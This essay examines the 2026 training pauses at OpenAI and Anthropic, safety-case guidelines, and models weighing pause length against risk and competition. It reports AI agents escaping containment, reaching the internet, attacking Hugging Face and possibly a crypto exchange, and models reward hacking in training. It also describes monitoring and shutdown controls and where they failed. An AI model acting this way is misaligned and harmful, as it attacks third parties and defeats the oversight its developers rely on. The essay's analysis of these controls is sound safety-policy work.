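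OpenAI decided to restart training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public found out on 23 October, when the company announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

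### Why a second pause came so soon

OpenAI had ended its first pause before finishing the repairs. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and it still had to move a significant number of Astra jobs to safer environments. It had also designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself give a model internet access. Reuters reports that in September a single configuration error gave a research model limited internet access.

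The company had also spent much of the first pause on containment, which doesn't change what a model is inclined to do. Nolan notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning environments, where models can learn to earn rewards in ways their trainers didn't intend. OpenAI did start applying its alignment methods at more stages of training and improving how it scores models' behaviour. But these changes take effect only through further training, so two weeks without reinforcement learning could not show whether they had worked.

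The second pause may also mean that OpenAI had become more cautious. In July, its agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI noticing. In September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training over an incident that, by its own account, involved only queries to a chatbot. But that account may be incomplete. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

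Earlier action might have made both pauses unnecessary. Two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Fixing the problems then would also have delayed some work, but OpenAI could have chosen which work to delay, and outsiders wouldn't have suffered from the problems going unfixed.

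### Safety cases for training runs

Three days after disclosing the September escape, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear engineering.

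A safety case supports a broad claim, such as that a run is safe enough to continue, with narrower claims that people can check. One of these might be that the model cannot reach the internet. The September escape would have disproved that claim and weakened the safety case for every other run that relied on the same network controls. Under OpenAI's guidelines, when someone finds a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, the company must immediately begin a planned pause of all the runs the flaw affects.

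The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what that involves. Staff and AI agents look for training tasks that a model could win by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Security testers keep attacking the sandbox and the infrastructure around it. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

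After the team writes its safety case, another employee writes a "dissent report" with any flaws they find in it and an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company must investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

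This reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the guidelines, training waits until the team has argued convincingly that it is safe, whereas a threshold rule lets training go ahead if the score is low. The team could still base its argument on the same unreliable low scores, but a colleague would have the job of pointing this out.

The individual vetoes also make it easier to stop a run than under the Preparedness Framework, where the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and *The New York Times*' account shows how a company can put a release date ahead of a warning. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them over the following weeks.

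### OpenAI's November account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by large numbers of people.

OpenAI made the first-stage changes in response to what went wrong in September. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI has also set up research jobs so that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a stop order.

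In September, by comparison, the model ran for two and a half hours after monitoring flagged it. The two times don't quite measure the same thing, since the 35 seconds start only when a person or a system orders the shutdown. A fast shutdown doesn't help if monitoring misses the problem or nobody acts on the alert. Offline training makes safety depend less on monitoring and on the response to alerts, because it limits what a model can do before anyone acts.

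### Anthropic's November delay

When the two summer pauses became public, the pseudonymous commentator Roon wrote on X (quoted by Nolan) that next time the companies should act "proactively", before agents escaped control. Anthropic's November decision comes closest to this, because the company held back a run it had not yet started, without an incident forcing it to.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, so it had no finished model to withhold, although some coverage treated the decision as a delayed release. The later start will probably delay the release too, but by how much depends on how quickly Anthropic completes the remaining stages. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

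Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. He also believes that good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the delay could matter more for its influence on rivals than for what Anthropic achieves in six weeks, though it has had less than a week to influence them so far.

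### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm much of what led to the summer pauses. Hugging Face knew that agents had broken into its servers, and AISI published its own account of what Mythos 5 did. But the public evidence that training stopped consists almost entirely of the companies' own statements, and neither company disclosed its summer pause until weeks after the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for METR to take part in an outside review, but the reviews covered the incidents rather than the pauses.

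Both companies released stronger models within a few months of their pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing its first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic also released new Fable and Mythos models in November. These releases are only a rough check on the pauses' effect, because the models might have arrived sooner without the pauses, or the companies might have made up the lost time.

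OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and 73 days later it restarted training after the second pause. The two pauses took up about 25 of those days, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run and many Astra jobs on hold for longer. These numbers don't measure how much progress the company lost, because smaller runs and other research continued for at least part of the time.

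An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could check whether the computers Anthropic had set aside for pretraining were idle, or whether the company was using them for later stages of training on other models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's tamper-proof records could similarly help auditors if they showed which training jobs had run and when.

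### Ad hoc and predictable pauses

The pauses show that a leading AI company can stop some of its most advanced training and restart it later. OpenAI and Anthropic did so while competing closely with each other and, according to Nolan, while reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. But they stopped only part of their work, and the two pauses whose exact lengths are known lasted two weeks or less.

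Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put in place the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing. OpenAI's second incident, less than three weeks later, supported this view, because the company's monitoring detected the escape but its controls neither prevented it nor stopped it quickly.

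Predictable rules would also help people inside the companies. The two OpenAI employees who warned about security had to persuade executives to put a release at risk. If a published rule had required OpenAI to stop testing until it fixed known security problems, the employees could have pointed to the rule, and the executives would have had to justify breaking it. Clear conditions for restarting also let others judge whether a company restarted too early. OpenAI published such conditions for its second pause but decided for itself when it had met them. Anthropic has given January as the earliest date for its delayed run but hasn't said how much safety progress would be enough.

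OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Eleven days before the September escape, its chief global affairs officer acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier companies largely set their own rules, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

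The advantage of ad hoc decisions is that a company can respond to something nobody foresaw. No rule written in 2025 would have mentioned 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board. A sensible policy would therefore set minimum conditions for stopping and leave the company free to stop sooner. OpenAI's September guidelines go some way towards this, since an unanswered alert or a newly discovered flaw would stop training without anyone first having to argue for it. If OpenAI makes them binding, its pauses will become more predictable. The verification Adler asked for would also require giving outsiders access to the evidence, and the other frontier companies would have to adopt similar rules for pacing to extend across the frontier.

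## Whether added time is worth its cost

Two weeks without training can be enough for a company to repair its network controls. A delay of a year or more would also postpone any benefits from the delayed models, so it needs a stronger justification. The case for a long delay has three premises: people can use the extra time to improve safety, time gained now is worth more than time gained later, and the reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits people lose by waiting.

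### Turning time into safety

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of how to use the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own failure. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they gained a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability and used it to work on alignment. The public would also have longer to debate how to use the technology.

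Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if that failed.

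Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety work halves it. After two years the risk is 5%, which fits Amodei's description of a great reduction. Getting it below 0.1% takes almost eight years. People who agree on these numbers could therefore still want delays of very different lengths.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to slowing down rather than stopping. He compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h and answered, "You need to stop the car!" After Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a better figure for Amodei's proposal. He calculates that if six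 more generations of Claude lie between now and the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would give us 84 extra days of life.

Slowing frontier research only postpones the danger unless researchers use the added time to learn how to avoid it. Developers should continue slowly if researchers can learn this only by studying more capable models, but they should pause if researchers can learn it just as well from existing ones. Amodei believes researchers could learn a great deal more from current models than they have so far, which is a better argument for pausing than for slowing down, at least until they have learned it. His reasons for continuing are mostly about the benefits of AI and competition from rivals.

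Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much depends on that rate. Gan models one company as it moves from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no level of ability by more than 12 months.

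Without safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the company's computing power went to safety, and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months at most, and it also has to develop the model. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

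Slowing down can increase the danger. A model in use has new chances to do harm every month, and slower progress means more months at each level of ability. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that if the share of computing power spent on safety stays the same, slower capabilities research lowers the total risk only when safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as in the main scenario. Below that level, the extra months of exposure add more risk than the extra knowledge removes.

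### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once stopped a line of research and used the time well. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. These experiments included giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance and adding DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

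Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Most of the paused recombinant DNA research could therefore restart after about seven months, though a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976, and by then Roy Curtiss had engineered a suitably weakened strain of *E. coli*.

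The danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The moratorium therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster, but it turned a vague worry into instructions that a laboratory could follow. It also didn't set the field back much. By 1978, scientists were using the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

Some of the safety work on AI resembles this. OpenAI knew that its training environments needed to be cut off from the internet, and it could do that within weeks. Alignment is different because nobody can yet say what would count as finished. The biologists could also weaken their bacteria without spoiling the experiments, whereas an AI model too weak to do harm would be too weak for most of the work its developer wants from it. An AI model can also search for gaps in its containment, which bacteria don't do. And most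 of the biologists depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, while AI companies get their money from investors and customers.

A few extra months can clearly improve containment, monitoring and security. The claim that an extra year or two would also improve alignment is a forecast, and the people who make it disagree by many years about how much time alignment needs.

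### Now or later

Someone who accepts that more time can make AI safer may still prefer to pause later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a pause does the most good after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they put it into general use. Researchers could then test that system, with its help, instead of guessing from weaker ones.

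In one of Bostrom's illustrative scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year before the system exists. The rate rises to 70% a year for the first three and a half months afterwards, then falls to 25% a year for the next twelve. A pause covering both periods, about 16 months, would cut the risk almost in half, while a pause of the same length before the system exists would cut it by about 6%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many of his scenarios the best plan is to speed up now and pause later.

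In Gan's model, it is better to do safety work early, because whatever researchers learn protects against every later model. The best schedule starts with more than a third of the company's computing power in safety research and reduces that share as capabilities grow. Doing more of the work later would be better only if safety research became at least three times as productive over the period. In Bostrom's scenario, it becomes more than 20 times as productive almost overnight. Neither assumption comes from data. However, if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, part of the jump Bostrom describes may already have happened.

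Waiting for the best moment to pause is also risky because people have to recognise it and be able to stop. An AI that does most of its developer's research could pass through the useful period in months. Studying such a system would be dangerous, given that weaker agents have already broken out of their tests.

Carlsmith proposes "building the brakes", meaning preparing to stop development before deciding when to stop. In his view, safety depends on progress in safety research, the ability to judge how large the risks are, and the ability to restrain development. Preparation makes sense even for someone who agrees with Bostrom about timing, since a late pause is useless if nobody can carry it out.

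Brakes of this kind are difficult to design. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler to arrange, but if the halt doesn't last long, people will soon need a way to continue safety research and approve new models. Doing this between countries might require sharing the technical secrets of the models under review.

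### What builds up during a pause

The overhang objection is that the inputs that make training powerful keep growing during a halt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and developers stop training for two years. Their first run after the halt can then be four times as large as their last one before it. The table compares this with no halt, and with a halt followed by a rule that limits each year's largest run to twice the size of the one before.

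| Year | No halt | Two-year halt, no limit afterwards | Two-year halt, then at most one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | No run | No run |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

A halt needs a rule for what happens when it ends, or most of the delay disappears. Without a limit after the halt, developers return to their original path on the day it ends. They skip the model in between, so nobody gets a year to find its faults and adapt to it. With the limit, every later model arrives a year late.

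Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may be a small example of a pause that adds much less time than it lasts. The company's other research continues, and in Lifland's model the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The jump may be less than fourfold. Companies that weren't allowed to train would probably buy fewer chips, although they would still need many to serve customers. Developers also learn from each run how to make the next one work, so a run four times as large as any before it might partly fail.

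The stored-up computing power could go to safety, too. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power for capabilities research instead of half, and use much of the difference for safety. Gan's companion paper also finds that an overhang can lower the risk, because the company spends fewer months at each dangerous level. That result assumes that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when the company takes it quickly, which people who worry about overhangs would deny.

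Better training methods are a more serious problem. If they tripled the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, after two years the first new run would be 36 times (4 × 9) as effective as the last one before the halt. Carlsmith points out that governments can restrict chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, much more easily than research into algorithms. With the same threefold yearly improvement, a group that had escaped the restrictions could match the old frontier after two years with a ninth of the chips. A limit on computing power would have to become stricter every year to have the same effect, and would eventually cover chips that ordinary businesses use.

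### Using up the willingness to pause

A pause might also make the next one harder to get. Bostrom suggests that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. If nobody heeds the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who made those calls lose credibility. Carlsmith shares some of this concern and worries that badly planned restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

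Events since 2023 give this worry little support. The call for a six-month pause that year failed and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace. The training pauses of 2026 were easy to tolerate, though, because customers kept the products they already had. A long delay that held back new medicines would be much harder for the public to tolerate.

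Practice may also make a later pause easier. Treaties and inspections take years to set up, so people who begin only when the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. OpenAI needed two attempts in 2026 to cut its training off from the internet properly, and it was better to discover this with a model that only sent queries to a chatbot than with a more dangerous one.

The opposite danger is a pause that never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the planned restart date arrives, the immediate risk of going ahead may feel worse than another short wait, and this may happen again at every later date. Writing down in advance the conditions for restarting would make this less likely.

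### What people lose by waiting

Amodei has personal reasons to care about the harm that delaying AI could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A year's delay would cause far fewer deaths than that unless the new AI could end nearly all death immediately, and even quickly invented medicines need trials and factories. People could also keep using existing models, so they would lose only the added benefits of stronger ones. Still, if AI does speed up medicine by years, many people will die because of a delay, and they won't benefit from the added safety.

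Economists and philosophers have built models to weigh these losses against the risk. Their conclusions range from launching immediately to never launching, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the basic model of Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, *δ*. A planner chooses the number of years of use, *T*, that maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing, *u*, of the survivors, whose consumption starts at *c*₀:

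e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The planner should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a person's annual consumption. As the economy grows and people get richer, they have less use for extra money but value staying alive as much as ever, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to annual consumption.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk.

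The length of time therefore depends heavily on how much rich people gain from getting richer, which has nothing to do with AI. The yearly risk also matters. At 2%, the planner should stop when the ratio reaches five, but it is already six, so society should never start. If AI also lengthens lives, people should accept much more risk, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

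In this basic model, a pause can't make AI safer because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting safety improve during a pause. After correcting a mistake in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best for some input values.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of economic output per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. By the same measure, a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a year's output.

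### Counting years of life

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He counts years of life, and only for people who already exist, who have about 40 left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

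Waiting may be better than either if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. The best length of time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before a successful launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ after it (0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

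| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If the research is fast, the wait can be short, and if it is extremely slow, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is never best once the risk is down to about 19%. Going ahead at that point carries nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but under the model's assumptions, more people would die of ordinary causes in another year than the safety research would be expected to save.

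That count is too high for short delays. The model assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year and that this chance doesn't rise with age, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual death rate is less than 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year among about 8.2 billion people. The rate for people alive today will rise as they get older, but over a few years the model overstates deaths about threefold. At the lower rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting roughly a decade, compared with eight months in the table.

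The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years of life expected from a successful launch are far away. An old or sick person also has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy young one, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner.

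Critics object most strongly that the analysis leaves out future generations. If everyone who might ever live counts, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths during a delay, and even a long wait for a small improvement in safety can be worthwhile. Bostrom made this argument in 2003. In the current analysis, he leaves that view for later work and writes that his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

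Besides wanting to live longer themselves, people alive today want their children to have good lives and may want humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people love their elderly parents as well as their children, but this doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Carlsmith accepts that people alive today would lose something from delay, and still thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal.

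Bostrom also considers the case where developers can test the system while they wait. The best plan then is to let the results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. This works only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

### Moving computing power to safety

Gan asks how much a company could reduce the risk of losing control of its AI by giving safety research more computing power, and how much service its customers would lose. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it has a 75% chance of losing control, a judgement from the AI Futures Project. Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

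The best schedule, which takes most of the extra computing power from customers early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. In both cases it removes nearly half of the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe.

Every capability still arrives on its original date, so these numbers aren't evidence for delay. In the 75% case, the company's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 49%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would raise it to 60%. If both figures were right, a company that refused to slow down could get most of the pause's benefit by serving its customers less.

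But the 60% is an assumption, and the 49% depends on it. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have that effect. If a real pause achieved much less, extra computing power for safety would also achieve much less. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything, perhaps because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors. In a version where the danger continues after that point, a simpler schedule with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

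Delay becomes more useful as the plan grows more ambitious. If customers may lose six times as much, taking computing power only from them lowers the risk to 30%. Also slowing capabilities research by roughly three to five months lowers it to between 15% and 21%. The current use of computing power is another reason to slow down. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The company therefore has relatively little to take from them, and under the model, it should get the extra computing power for safety by slowing capabilities research.

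## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

Gan's calculations treat a developer as if it had no competitors. The most common objection to slowing down is that if only careful developers do it, the frontier will move as fast as before and less careful developers will lead it. People would then face the same dangerous abilities at about the same time, with worse safeguards. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to stop.

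The objection to slowing down alone rests on two factual claims. One is that a close competitor would keep going at full speed, even without the leader's work to learn from. The other is that whoever took the lead would be less careful than the current leader, even after that leader stopped competing for first place.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

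A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the rival could win with any safety level below 0.7. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, and scores 0.2. To beat that, the rival would need a safety level below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to the rival, while losing to the leader is worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the rival doesn't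 try. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

The paper solves only for the equilibrium, but its rules also give the results of other choices.

| What the teams do | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.6 | 0.3 | Leader | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Leader is fully careful, rival adjusts | 1 | Just under 0.7 | Rival | 30% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
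| Leader is fully careful, rival takes no precautions | 1 | 0 | Rival | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Both are fully careful | 1 | 1 | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

If only the leader is careful, it loses the race, but disaster becomes less likely because the rival can take more precautions and still win. Racing is safer only against a rival that would take no precautions whatever the leader did. Against that rival, the leader could hold the risk of disaster to about 70% by racing, versus 100% by standing aside. So the case for racing depends on whether competitors are careless by nature or because of the competition. OpenAI's executives told worried employees that testing had to move fast to meet release dates, which suggests that competition is at least part of the cause.

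The table also shows that both teams do better if both are fully careful than if both race, so both have a reason to agree to be careful. But a rival that secretly broke the agreement would get 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the leader needs some way to check that the rival is complying. If enmity were 1, the rival would gain nothing from the leader's safe success and would have no reason to agree.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams can lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't feel it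 had to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its position. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they know their own capabilities or everybody's. With five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know neither team's capability would choose complete safety, while the risk is 56% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both.

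This complicates the case for having companies publish how capable their models are, because competitors can use the same reports to see how close the race is. However, an agreement to slow down also requires information, and the paper notes that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Another important limitation of the model is that its teams cannot learn from one another, whereas a company that trails in AI can copy the leader.

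### How far behind China is

A single American company has little room to slow frontier research by itself, but the United States as a whole has more. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in November 2026, so if one stopped, the other would soon be well ahead.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate predates most of this year's acceleration, and it relies on benchmarks, which don't measure everything that matters. In an outline of two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. The better future has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in model intelligence, according to the summary site TokenFeed, and requires closing loopholes in export controls. If that lead is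 the goal, Anthropic presumably thinks the present one is shorter.

Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compare the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model startled American politicians in January 2025, with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. They think people are so preoccupied with who is winning that they don't ask basic questions. But the objection to slowing down depends only on Chinese companies competing to build better models, which they do even if nobody in Beijing is racing towards superintelligence.

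Chinese companies can benefit from American work by reading published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, TokenFeed reports. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much slower Chinese progress would be without distillation. Stealing a model's weights would help more, since the thief would have the whole model at once.

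Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If that is right, the claim that the frontier would move just as fast is partly wrong.

The reply is that copying helps a follower reach the frontier but not pass it. But Chinese companies also do their own research, and an American slowdown wouldn't stop them from buying chips or hiring people. Suppose they are seven months behind. If American companies paused and Chinese companies advanced at the Americans' previous rate, they would catch up in seven months. If they managed only half that rate without new American work to copy, they would take 14 months. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of pausing, Chinese companies limited to half speed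 on their own would never catch up.

So the United States can probably delay by some months without losing its lead, and perhaps by longer if it slows down rather than stops. It would lose its lead if it delayed for many years, which is how long Lifland thinks safety needs. Lifland accepts this and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Better security would help in the meantime, because a slowdown gains less time if somebody steals the models.

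### Why rival companies cannot simply agree

American companies could slow down together more easily than they could alone, but US competition law restricts what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company acting by itself, so OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to pause their own training. But an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could violate the law, because to a customer it looks much like an agreement to sell something worse.

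On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs seek an injunction and triple damages. They argue that the slowdown would hurt paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

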